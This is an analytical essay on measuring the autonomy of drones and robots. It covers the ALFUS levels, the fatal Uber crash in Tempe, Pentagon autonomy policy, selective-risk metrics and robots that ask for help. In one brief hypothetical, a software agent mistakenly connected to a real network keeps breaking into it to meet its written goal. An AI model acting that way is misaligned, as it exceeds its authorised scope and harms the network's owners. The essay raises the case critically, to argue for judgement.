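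Jamieson and Skraaning explain the conflict more broadly, arguing that simple and complex systems differ in kind. On this view, results from a student working alone at a laboratory task may not apply to a control room. Professional crews have practised for emergencies, and one member may notice what another has missed.

Given the objection about the valve, the study does not refute the lumberjack effect. But it suggests that more automation need not make experts worse at handling a fault elsewhere in the plant, which is a large part of their job. Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis included few studies of real operators in realistic settings, and consider its relevance to such work an open question.

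Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*, also used students, and compared two levels that designers often have to choose between. The students worked through an emergency procedure. Under management by consent, the automation acted when the operator told it to. Under management by exception, it ran essentially by itself but needed approval for critical decisions. The ALFUS group called similar levels operation by permission and operation by exception.

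The students rated their overall workload at 22 out of 100 at the lower level and 25 at the higher level, a difference that was not significant. Their rating of time pressure rose from 19 to 28. Yet they responded about a fifth faster to a secondary task at the higher level, which suggests that they had more attention to spare.

Schreck and colleagues also compared their results with an earlier experiment in which students used no automation. Time pressure was rated 32 without automation, 19 with consent and 28 with exception. The comparison with the earlier experiment is rough, because those students worked in crews of three and did the steps in a different order.

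### Supervising several drones

An operator who runs several machines has to divide their attention even when every machine works properly. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment with four simulated drones, the operators who received recommendations struggled most, because the recommendations gave them more to do.

In another paper, Cummings and Mitchell warn that operators may lose skills and awareness when there is too much automation. When there is too little, they may have more to remember than they can manage in routine work, and may face chaos when something fails.

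How often automation needs the operator's attention can matter as much as its level. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (2013) tested three rates of automatic replanning with one operator supervising a network of different types of unmanned vehicles. Faster replanning could raise the operator's workload and worsen performance. For example, if reviewing a plan takes 15 seconds, a new plan every minute takes up a quarter of the operator's time, while one every 20 seconds takes up three quarters at the same level of automation.

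The display also affects how aware operators feel. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, had people monitor autonomous ground and aerial vehicles in hazardous situations. Workload rose and fell with the demands of the situation. Participants reported better awareness with tactile signals, with or without visual ones, than with visual signals alone, and the tactile signals did not add to their workload. Because participants rated their own awareness, the study does not show that they would have caught more failures.

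Research on partly automated cars is also divided. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier studies in which automation left drivers with an unsuitable workload, and others in which workload was about the same as in manual driving. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often.

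### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo driven by Uber's software, with an operator in the driver's seat. The car was not an unmanned system because the operator was aboard, but her job was to supervise it by watching the road and the software and taking over in an emergency.

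The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report describes the system as intended for level 4, where nobody has to watch the road. But the software was unfinished, so the operator had the duties of a level 2 driver. Uber also required her to keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake.

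The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
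| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore could not identify the "vehicle", the "unknown object" and the "bicycle" as one person moving steadily across the road. Uber also had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

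With 1.2 seconds left before impact, only braking harder than Uber's limit allowed could have prevented the collision. The software then suppressed braking for one second without alerting the operator. Uber had added this delay because it worried about false alarms, and relied on the operator to act in the meantime. With 0.2 seconds left, an alarm sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after.

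Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, the emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

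### What an intervention count would have shown

Records of interventions would have given little warning of the crash. About 19 minutes before it, the software alerted the operator that it was disengaging. She took control 3 seconds later, logged the event and switched the software back on 10 seconds after taking control. A supervisor reading the log would have seen a prompt response. She did not intervene from then until the crash, so the car would have scored 10 for human independence over that period if scored on steering time alone.

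On the first loop of the same trip, she had looked down for 26.5 uninterrupted seconds on the road where the crash later happened. A car travelling at the 45 mph limit covers a third of a mile in that time. Nothing went wrong on that loop, so a count of interventions would have missed her inattention.

Her record and the fleet's were also reassuring. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times. In the 18 months before the crash, the company recorded 37 crashes and incidents with its software driving, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car.

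The useful evidence was in the videos from cameras that Uber had pointed at its operators. The company found 18 operators breaking its phone rule in less than a year, but it rarely reviewed the videos, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the videos of the operator in the crash. Checking how often operators looked away could have revealed the danger while the intervention count was still zero.

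Uber had also assumed that better equipment left less for people to do. Until autumn 2017, a second person sat in each car and made notes about the software's behaviour. Uber then installed a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, had the driver take them as well as monitor the car, and used the freed staff to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that this increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed someone who might have noticed a hazard. When testing resumed, Uber put a second operator back in the car and added a camera system that sends an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds.

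The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people watch a system less carefully because it seldom fails. One crash cannot show how much the automation contributed, since she also deliberately broke the rules by watching television. But a person steering by hand could hardly have looked down for 26.5 seconds without leaving the lane. With the software driving, she could neglect the job for most of an hour without visible consequence.

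### Predicting the operator from the level

A drone's level of autonomy can predict what happens if the operator does nothing. On Sheridan's list, a drone at level 5 waits for approval, while one at level 6 goes ahead. The experiments also give some reason to expect better routine performance at higher levels. But the level does not reliably predict workload, which also depends on deadlines and how often the machine asks for attention. It also cannot show whether a particular operator is ready to take over, which depends on training, the display and whether the operator is watching.

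Even a buyer who accepts the lumberjack effect cannot tell from the level whether more automation is worth having. Suppose operators make errors in 5% of routine jobs with a less automated drone and 2% with a more automated one. When the automation fails, they miss the problem 20% of the time with the first drone and 60% with the second. If it fails in 1 job out of 100, then over 10,000 jobs:

| Drone | Routine errors | Missed failures |
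|---|---|---|
| Less automated | 495 | 20 |
| More automated | 198 | 60 |

The more automated drone avoids 297 routine errors but adds 40 missed failures. It is better only if a missed failure is less than about 7 times as bad as a routine error. If the automation fails in only 1 job out of 1,000, the limit rises to about 75 times. But people tend to be worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so the 60% miss rate would probably rise. At 80%, the limit would fall to 50 times.

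## Why independence is not good judgement

An operator may have little to do because the machine decides well, because it never asks for help, or because nobody is watching it. A scale that ranks machines by how little their operators do gives the same rank in all three cases, so the rank does not show whether the machine has good judgement. Good judgement here means choosing actions that serve the assigned purpose within its limits, including choosing when to stop or ask.

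Suppose three drones each spend an hour on the order "inspect the bridge":

| Drone | What happened | Usable photographs out of 100 | Closest approach to the cables | Operator's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | It retook its blurred photographs and waited for a gust to pass | 98 | 4 metres | 0% |
| B | It cannot check its photographs or call anyone, and flew on through the gust | 71 | 1 metre | 0% |
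| C | It called twice about the gust, but the operator had left the room, so it carried on | 83 | 2 metres | 0% |

All three reach level 10 on intervention time. Drone C had enough judgement to request operator input, but its designers had given it no safe action to take when nobody answered.

### Deciding and deciding well

Bruce Clough, whose team drew up the Air Force Research Laboratory's chart, distinguished automatic machines from autonomous ones. In Frost and colleagues' summary, an automatic system such as an autopilot carries out its plan exactly as programmed, while an autonomous guidance system can decide on actions without outside influence. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes the team's description of a fully autonomous aircraft as one that turns human goals into tasks, carries them out without human intervention and "has authority to make all decisions". The aircraft has that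 authority because people grant it, whether or not its decisions are good.

Intelligence is also distinct from independence. Frost and colleagues leave intelligence tests out of their survey of autonomy measures because a system's intelligence does not predict whether it will attain its goals. For example, a drone with excellent planning software can fail because its map is out of date, while simple software can be enough for a clear route.

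The fourth ALFUS workshop recorded the question of which machine is more autonomous, one that follows an efficient prepared plan or one that makes a less efficient plan as it goes. Clough's distinction suggests that the machine that makes its own plan is more autonomous, because the other decides nothing. The ALFUS planning metric supports the same answer.

Knowing how autonomous two machines are is not enough to choose between them. Suppose one robotic lawn mower follows a programmed route and finishes in 40 minutes, but gets stuck if someone has left a chair on the grass, which adds 100 minutes. Another plans its own route around obstacles and always takes 60 minutes. If there is an obstacle on a fraction p of days, the first mower takes 40 + 100p minutes on average, which equals 60 when p is 0.2. The programmed mower is therefore faster on average unless something is in the way more than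 one day in five, so a buyer also needs to know how often the lawn has obstacles.

### Self-sufficient or merely unsupervised

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, trace the confusion to the word itself. "Autonomy" can mean self-sufficiency, the ability to take care of oneself, or self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A machine can have plenty of one and little of the other:

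| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-directedness** | Over-trust: people let the machine act freely in situations it cannot handle | A good match, if people understand what the machine is doing |
| **Low self-directedness** | Burden: people have to do most of the work | Under-reliance: the machine could do more than people let it |

Their example of under-reliance is NASA's early Mars rovers. The rovers could do more on their own than NASA allowed. A large team of engineers micromanaged them because a mistake would have been very expensive.

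The human independence axis of ALFUS mostly distinguishes the rows of this table. An over-trusted drone and a capable one both score high because their operators do little, while a rover that engineers don't trust scores as low as a machine that can do nothing by itself. The alternative ALFUS method, which records whether the human or the machine performs each of the seven abilities, also doesn't measure how good the decisions are.

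Bradshaw and colleagues also give this as one reason to doubt that levels form a proper order. If a company stops supervising a drone without improving it, the drone moves up a scale of independence and its results get worse. They advise designers to increase independence and capability together. Even then, they warn that people find it hard to work with a capable machine that does not show what it is doing or when it will finish. Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018) add in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* that new automation gives operators the extra job of monitoring it, a job that may not appear in a count of interventions.

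The distinction is the clearest account of what goes wrong with levels, but Bradshaw and colleagues provide no way to measure self-sufficiency, so a buyer who accepts the table still has to find out which column a vehicle belongs in. They also expected machines' reasoning to remain limited in generality, which was a safer prediction in 2013 than it is now. The argument does not depend on that prediction. Better software makes a machine more self-sufficient, but people still decide how freely it may act and can decide wrongly.

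### Mines, toasters and a television show

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, separates three meanings of autonomy in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, an article in War on the Rocks. The first is the human's relationship to the machine, which may stop and wait for a person, run while a person watches and can step in, or run with no way for a person to step in. The second is the machine's complexity, from a tripwire to software that learns. The third is the type of decision the machine makes.

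Scharre compares a mine with a toaster. Both work without a human once someone has set them, and both rely on a simple mechanical switch, so they match in independence and complexity but differ in what the switch does. Scharre concludes that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless without naming the task, and that "full autonomy" is meaningless altogether, because no machine could perform every military task by itself.

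Human independence in ALFUS corresponds to Scharre's first dimension, and mission complexity partly covers the third. Scharre's dimensions show risk better because they cover what happens when the machine acts, but none of them measures how often the machine is right. Two mine-clearing robots could have the same human supervision, complexity and task, yet one could miss ten times as many mines as the other.

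Human involvement does not guarantee good judgement either. Scharre also mentions systems that take control from a person, such as those that pull up a fighter aircraft when a disoriented pilot is about to fly into the ground. If the pilot intervened to override the system at that moment, the aircraft would be lost.

Newman regards autonomy as all or nothing and dependent on the user. On this view, a developer creates automation, which becomes autonomy only when the person who is liable trusts the machine enough to stop supervising it. The same drone may therefore be autonomous for one user but not another, and its status may change over time. Newman accepts that even a simple machine such as a lift can be autonomous, and the same reasoning would apply to a washing machine.

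For Newman, supervising means both watching and being willing to act, so a person who could act but does not watch has left the machine to operate autonomously. By this rule, the Uber car in Tempe became autonomous each time its operator looked down at the television show and stopped being autonomous when she looked up, although its software stayed the same. Newman would presumably reply that autonomy is supposed to follow from trust, and that Uber, which was also responsible for the car, had not agreed to leave it unsupervised. That leaves open whose trust counts when a company and its operator disagree.

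Newman's definition at least makes it hard to mistake autonomy for praise of the machine. But a yes or no gives a buyer even less information than a level. The buyer would learn that somebody had trusted the drone, but not whether that trust was justified.

### The Defense Science Board's case against levels

The strongest official criticism came from *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, which gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice. The board's task force on autonomy reviewed many of the Pentagon-funded studies of autonomy levels, called the levels "counter-productive" and told the Pentagon to abandon them.

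The task force complained that the department made too little use of proven autonomous functions, such as automatic landing and returning to base after losing contact. Two people often operated a small drone, one flying it and the other watching the video. The task force thought that, with existing software, one part-time operator could run several drones instead.

The task force objected to how programme managers had used Sheridan's levels. In its reading, Sheridan had offered a vocabulary for describing how a human and a machine share the work at a given moment. Managers had turned it into a development plan, with each level as the next thing to build. Engineers then built the functions each level required, instead of asking which combination of human and machine would do the job best. The task force said this produced brittle designs, which worked in the expected conditions and needed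 extra people in any others.

The proposed replacement has three views of a system. The first covers whom the autonomy helps: the person controlling a vehicle, the leader of a team or the commander of a mission. The second covers when it helps, because preparing for a flight, flying it and landing afterwards may each need a different division of work. The third consists of five trade-offs, which the task force illustrated mainly with experience from the Predator and other drones:

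| Trade-off | What can go wrong | The task force's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Best performance in expected conditions, or resilience in unexpected ones | The system is brittle | Planners expected 20 continuous patrols, demand rose to 85, and one patrol could take 170 people to support |
| Efficiency or thoroughness in planning | The machine keeps following a plan that no longer fits | None |
| Central or distributed control | Coordination costs too much, or commanders micromanage | A vehicle on a stealth mission may have more autonomy on board |
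| A local or a wide view | People get more data than they can use | The Predator needed 30% more analysts, yet 5% of its data reached soldiers on foot |
| Short-term or long-term goals | People and machines stop coordinating well | Automatic take-off and landing could have saved 30% of the Predator's operating costs |

The planning trade-off bears most directly on judgement. An efficient planner saves computing time by assuming that the world will stay as expected, so it may not detect a change. Even if it does, it may improvise a plan that fails to account for an important constraint. The programmed lawn mower has the first problem, and a mower that avoided the chair by driving through a flower bed would have the second.

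The figure of 170 people is a good reason to distrust any measure that counts only the operator, because an aircraft can need very little steering and still need many people to maintain it, launch it and study its pictures. The figure is weaker evidence that autonomy levels caused the problem. The number of patrols more than quadrupled, which would have strained the system under almost any design, and the task force did not compare programmes with and without levels.

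The task force's replacement also lacks what the Army's contract writers had wanted from ALFUS, a requirement that a tester can check. It gives designers better questions to ask but no score or pass mark. The task force offered the framework only as a starting point. It said that balancing resilience against performance would require a formal measure of brittleness, but it did not provide one.

Bradshaw and colleagues describe the board's report as the immediate reason for their article, and quote it at length. The report cites several works by David Woods, one of the article's four authors. The two critiques are therefore closer to a single argument than to independent findings.

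The department took up the framework but kept using levels. In *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, Bornstein (2015) presented the three views to defence contractors on behalf of the Pentagon's working group on autonomy. Three months later, the Air Force's chief scientist published a plan that still used levels.

### What ALFUS left to the mission goals

ALFUS has two answers to the objection. One is in its definition of contextual autonomous capability, which refers to the human independence "that can be allowed" during a mission. On a strict reading, drone B does not qualify for level 10, because nobody who knew it would pass within a metre of the cables would have allowed it to fly alone.

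The objection would largely disappear if assessors could measure allowable independence. But the five metrics for the axis measure what the operator did, planned, ordered or found tiring, and how the machine communicated. None measures what a well-informed person would have permitted, and Huang and colleagues do not say who that person should be.

The other answer is to measure performance separately from autonomy. Huang and colleagues write that the mission goals should cover tolerances, repeatability and safety margins. The level then describes how a machine carries out its mission, and a machine that misses its goals has failed, whatever its level. This division is sensible because one number doesn't have to measure both autonomy and performance.

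A system can be judged against its goals only if they state which errors are tolerable. All three drones arguably carried out the order "inspect the bridge". Suppose the client had instead asked for at least 95 usable photographs and a distance of 3 metres from the cables. Drone A would have passed and the other two would have failed, regardless of their level 10 autonomy.

Written goals can cover only the errors that somebody has foreseen. The client might not have thought to forbid flying low over a wedding party under the bridge. A sensible operator would wait without being told, and handling such cases is a large part of an operator's job. The client could add a rule about weddings, but the next unforeseen case might be a school trip or a loose dog.

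Software agents can also cause harm outside their assigned task. Suppose testers tell an agent to break into a simulated network but mistakenly connect it to a real one. An agent with good judgement would stop when it found signs that the network was real, while a reckless one would carry on and meet its written goal.

Huang and colleagues considered adding performance to the framework through a "hidden" or fourth axis, which they thought of calling the "performer" axis. Their questions for it are about capacity: how many missions a machine can handle, whether it can handle them at once, how well it switches between them, and how much time or other resources each switch takes. A machine could do well on all of these and still choose badly. A drone that switches instantly between inspecting a bridge and searching for a missing walker might photograph the wrong pier and search the wrong valley.

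The framework's mission complexity axis already includes some measures closer to judgement. One compares the effectiveness and efficiency of the machine's planning with that of operators' plans. Another covers the results of the machine's cost-benefit analysis, such as the fuel it saves or the intelligence it gathers. These measures are useful, but they count towards the difficulty of the mission, so a drone that found a better route on the same mission would appear to have flown a harder one.

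Huang and colleagues' description of the highest degree of capability does include judgement. Such a machine completes all its missions, adapts to changes, gets the most benefit and keeps costs and risks low, all without an operator. An assessor cannot confirm most of that description by averaging the scores. A vehicle could reach a high average on hard missions in hard terrain without help and still take risks that its owners would never have accepted.

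### When a quiet operator is good evidence

Independence and judgement often go together, though this depends on the operator. Operators step in when they see a mistake, so a machine that makes fewer mistakes should need less help.

Suppose a company has a drone that makes a serious error on 2% of flights and an older model that does so on 10%. A client gets one of them at random and does not know which. The drone then flies 30 times, and the operator never intervenes. If the operator intervenes only to correct errors, the chances are:

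| Operator | Chance of 30 quiet flights with the better drone | Chance with the older drone | Chance that the client has the better drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of errors | 58% | 6% | 91% |
| Catches 10% of errors | 94% | 74% | 56% |

A month without interventions is good evidence that the client has the better drone if the operator was attentive, but hardly any evidence if the operator was not. An inattentive operator also makes such a month more likely with either drone, so the record looks more impressive even though it is less informative. An autonomy level based on interventions should therefore come with some evidence that the operator was watching, but few published levels include any.

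The other defence is to include performance in the definition. The US Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) describes autonomy as the degree to which a system can achieve its goals independently while "performing well under significant uncertainties", for long periods, with little communication and despite failures. Under this definition, drone B is not very autonomous, because it performed badly. But to work out how autonomous it is, an assessor now has to check its photographs as well as the operator's time.

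The plan keeps levels as settings for individual functions, ranging from manual control through recommendations and supervised operation to operation without human intervention. The airman picks a setting after considering how far to trust the system, whether its work can be checked, how risky the operation is and how necessary autonomy is to it. This avoids the board's complaint that a level describes a whole vehicle for a whole mission.

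The airman also judges the machine before choosing the level, so the level records a decision about trust and does not have to serve as evidence for it. This is the most defensible use of levels, and the objection that independence is not good judgement barely affects it. A level is still a convenient way to tell a crew who is supposed to be doing what. It becomes misleading when someone outside the crew reads it as a rating of the machine.

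### Weapons and human judgement

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by their independence from an operator, not by how well they choose targets. Both the original version, issued in November 2012, and the revision that replaced it in January 2023 define an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

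Both versions also require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not ban the development of autonomous weapons, as a later Defense Science Board report pointed out (covered in C4ISRNET, 2016), but it subjects them to a stricter review. It also does not require a person to approve every shot. *Autonomous Horizons* uses stricter wording, calling human decision-making on the use of force a fundamental requirement.

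People can exercise judgement before a weapon fires. Phalanx, a 20 mm gun that automatically searches for, tracks and engages incoming threats, protected bases in Iraq and had recorded more than 100 intercepts there by 2010, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A commander might switch on such a gun only during rocket attacks, and only after clearing friendly aircraft from the area. The gun would then operate autonomously within limits that a person had carefully considered. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator might select forty targets from a computer's list without looking at any of them. This would involve far more human intervention than the commander's use of the gun, but much less judgement.

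The 2012 version of the directive also required a weapon to complete an engagement within a time frame consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it could not, it had to end the engagement or ask the operator for further input. The 2023 version adds limits on the geographic area. This rule comes closer to requiring good judgement than anything in the ALFUS scores, because it covers what the machine must do when it cannot carry out an engagement as intended.

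Asking an operator helps only if someone answers, and no one answered drone C. Ending the engagement works without an answer, but it leaves a base under rocket attack without the gun.

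## Measures that count errors as well as interventions

Independence doesn't show whether a machine decides well, so a fuller measure has to record who made each decision and whether it was right. Statisticians do this for software that can decline to answer, such as a program that reads X-rays and passes the doubtful ones to a doctor. They measure the software's coverage, which is the share of decisions it makes alone, and its selective risk, which is the share of those decisions that are wrong.

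If a machine faces N decisions, gets C right alone and gets E wrong alone, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives the formulas as:

coverage = (C + E) / N

selective risk = E / (C + E)

A machine that refers every decision to a person has a coverage of zero and an undefined selective risk (0/0). *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes selective risk as the risk of a "silent" failure, an error in a decision the machine did not flag. A machine can usually lower this risk by referring more decisions, but this also lowers its coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener named this the risk-coverage trade-off in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010).

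### Two drones and 100 decisions

Suppose two inspection drones, X and Y, each face the same 100 decisions, such as whether to fly on through a gust:

| | Drone X | Drone Y |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions it makes alone | 95 | 80 |
| Wrong decisions among these | 8 | 1 |
| Decisions it refers to the operator | 5 | 20 |
| Coverage | 95% | 80% |
| Selective risk | 8.4% | 1.25% |

Drone X ranks higher on independence, but a decision it makes alone is almost seven times as likely to be wrong as one Drone Y makes alone. The better choice depends on how serious the errors are. Suppose an error is c times as bad as a referral, and the operator answers every referral correctly. The total burden, measured in referrals, is then 8c + 5 for X and c + 20 for Y, so Y is better once c exceeds 15/7, or about 2.1. If a referral takes the operator a minute, X is better when an error means a 90-second retake of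 a blurred photograph, and Y is far better when an error means hitting a cable.

The same penalties determine when a drone should refer a decision. If the penalty is c for an error and 1 for a referral, a drone with probability p of being right has an expected penalty of (1 − p)c when it decides alone. It should therefore do so only when p is greater than 1 − 1/c. When the penalty for an error is 10 times that for a referral, the drone needs to be more than 90% sure, and when it is 100 times, more than 99% sure. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces rules of this kind to work by Chow in 1970.

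*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) also analyses two other options for a company that cannot put a price on errors. The company can set a maximum risk and maximise coverage within it, or it can set the coverage, perhaps because it has only one operator, and minimise risk. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied the first option to neural networks. The user picks a risk level, and the software rejects as many cases as it must to meet that level with high probability.

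Operators also make mistakes, so *READY or Not* (2026), on AI agents in businesses, evaluates human review as part of the system. If operators get 10% of referrals wrong, X costs 8.5c + 5 and Y costs 3c + 20, and the break-even value of c rises from 2.1 to 2.7. If they get half wrong, X is cheaper whatever an error costs, because Y's extra referrals cause more errors than they prevent.

### Comparing drones at the same coverage

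Drone X may have better software than its selective risk suggests. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues that risks measured at different coverages cannot be compared fairly, and compares systems at matched coverage instead. To match the drones' coverage, X would have to refer 15 more decisions, those with the lowest confidence, so that both drones decide 80 alone.

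If those 15 decisions include seven of X's eight errors, one error remains in 80 decisions, the same as for Y. The two drones then differ only in a setting, which the company can change in a minute. But if X's errors are no more common among its least certain decisions, the 15 extra referrals remove only one or two errors, and its selective risk stays at about 8.4%. No setting will lower that risk, because X's certainty about a decision does not indicate how likely the decision is to be wrong.

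Errors at matched coverage thus measure part of what Bradshaw and colleagues called self-sufficiency, because those errors depend on what the drone can do.

### Flying against a human pilot

A drone can make 99 good decisions and still fail its mission because of one bad one. Larry Young of NASA's Ames Research Center worked on measures that cover whole tasks and missions. *System Analysis Applied to Autonomy* (Young, Yetter and Guynn, 2005) described a NASA scale for high-altitude aircraft based on the pilot's "hands-on time", which is 100% at level 0, then 80%, 50%, 20% and less than 5% at levels 1 to 4. Level 5 covers groups of aircraft that one operator can manage. The paper's method assesses mission success separately from the autonomy level.

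Young (2007), in *Feasibility of Turing-Style Tests for Autonomous Aerial Vehicle "Intelligence"*, went on to propose a test modelled on Alan Turing's, in which a machine passes if its conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. Experts watch an aircraft perform tasks such as hovering, landing and flying a slalom. Pilots fly half of the tasks and software flies the rest, and the experts do not know which is which. They rate each task 1 if they think a semi-autonomous system flew it, 2 for a fully autonomous system, 3 for an inexperienced pilot and 4 for an experienced one. Only the ratings of tasks that software flew go into the score:

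score = (a / 4) × (1 + level of autonomy) × average rating

In Young's illustration, a is 1.666, so a level 5 aircraft that experts always mistake for one with an experienced pilot scores 10. Multiplying the level by the rating again mixes independence and quality, so a level 3 aircraft with an average rating of 3 scores 5, the same as a level 5 aircraft with an average rating of 2. The test also rewards flying like a human pilot, so software could lose points for flying more steadily than any human.

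Young's last version is more useful. Software and human operators fly the same simulated missions, and the evaluator divides the software's average success by the humans'. If the software succeeds on 72% of missions and people on 80%, the ratio is 0.9. The evaluator also checks whether operators step in during these missions more than the stated level of autonomy allows. If they do, the level must be lowered or some of the simulations do not count, so a company cannot raise its success rate with undeclared help.

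The ratio would also be 0.9 if the software succeeded on 36% of missions and people on 40%. Young recommends looking at the two rates themselves, since low figures for both suggest that the aircraft is unsuitable for the mission, whoever flies it. The paper is a proposal and has no trial results. Young expected the test to become less adequate on its own as missions required more planning.

### Goals achieved under uncertainty

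Like the US Air Force, the control engineer Panos Antsaklis includes success in the definition of autonomy. Under this definition, a system is autonomous only with respect to particular goals and uncertainties, and must be able to achieve all those goals under all those uncertainties without outside intervention. *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* (Antsaklis, 2020) compares an airport train with a car. Both carry people from one place to another, but the train runs on protected rails, while the car has to cope with pedestrians, weather and other drivers. A car that could do this alone would be more autonomous than the train.

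A goal can include a success rate, and the definition then distinguishes the two drones. If the goal is to get at least 95% of decisions right, drone X is not autonomous, because it gets only 87 of its 95 decisions right, or 92%. Drone Y gets 99% right in the conditions where it does not call its operator, so it is autonomous within those conditions, and a buyer would want to know what they are.

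The definition is more useful than the numbers Antsaklis derives from it. Antsaklis defines the level of autonomy as a measure of the goals multiplied by a measure of the uncertainties, or as a measure of the goals divided by a measure of the interventions needed, but does not prescribe the measures. If a buyer counts correct outcomes as goals and referrals as interventions, X gets 92/5 = 18.4 and Y gets 99/20 = 5.0. X scores almost four times as high, despite making seven more errors.

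The scores in Antsaklis's own example, the SAE levels for cars, are just as sensitive to scaling. Changing the scale for interventions can lower a level 4 car's score from 80 to 5, while a level 5 car scores 100 on both scales.

### Robots that ask for help

The measures so far grade a finished machine. Designers can also start from the success rate they want and have the machine ask for as much help as it needs to reach it. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, did this for robots that use a language model, software trained on text, to plan their actions. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. Their method, KnowNo, works as follows:

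1. The researchers collect example situations, 400 in their experiments, and label the right action in each.
2. They record how much confidence the language model gives to the right action in each example.
3. They set a threshold that the right action reaches in enough of the examples. For a target of 85%, that means 341 of the 400.
4. In a new situation, the language model lists four possible actions, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model gives each a confidence score.
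5. The robot discards every option below the threshold. If one is left, it acts. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

If the threshold is 0.3 and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.35, both remain as options and the robot asks for help. If the scores are 0.8 and 0.1, only the plastic bowl remains, so the robot picks it up.

This technique is called conformal prediction, and its guarantee comes from counting. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, it is equally likely to take any place when all 401 are ranked by confidence in the right action. The right action therefore has at least a 341/401 chance, or 85%, of reaching the threshold. Ren and colleagues make the threshold slightly stricter to be 99% sure that their particular 400 examples give the promised rate. For tasks with several steps, they rank whole sequences by the lowest confidence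 in any right step.

The language model's confidence does not have to be accurate, because a poor model only leads to more questions. In a test of kitchen tasks, Ren and colleagues got the right plan 87% of the time with each of two models, but one needed help in 67% of cases and the other in 86%.

They also had a robot arm sort toy food according to a person's preferences, with a target of 75%:

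| Method | Tasks completed | Steps with help | Trials with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Keep options until their total confidence passes a cutoff | 72% | 72% | 100% |

KnowNo almost doubled the success rate and came within a point of the target, but a person had to help in nearly every trial. The robot would rank low on any scale of independence, and it should, because it fails most of its tasks alone.

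The guarantee covers all decisions, including those a person helped with, so it does not limit selective risk. Suppose a robot asks about 60 decisions out of 100, gets correct answers to all of them, and then gets 25 of the other 40 wrong. It meets a target of 75% correct decisions, but its selective risk is 62.5%. A buyer who plans to leave the robot alone between questions needs both figures.

### Choosing when to ask

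More recent work tries to get the same success from fewer questions. *Reasoning Knowledge-Gap in Drone Planning via LLM-based Active Elicitation* (Fang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that asks yes-or-no questions only when the answer could change its plan. If it sees smoke, it plans one route assuming the smoke is safe and another assuming it is dangerous, and it does not ask if the routes are nearly the same. This is a workable test of when a call to the operator is "appropriate", which the ALFUS communication metric left undefined.

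In a simulated search of a burning warehouse, a drone succeeded 77% of the time when it asked no questions. It succeeded every time both when it asked about everything uncertain, with an average of 2.0 questions, and when it asked selectively, with an average of 1.4. In 20 trials with a real drone that had to find the right box of medicine, asking questions raised the success rate from 35% to 100%.

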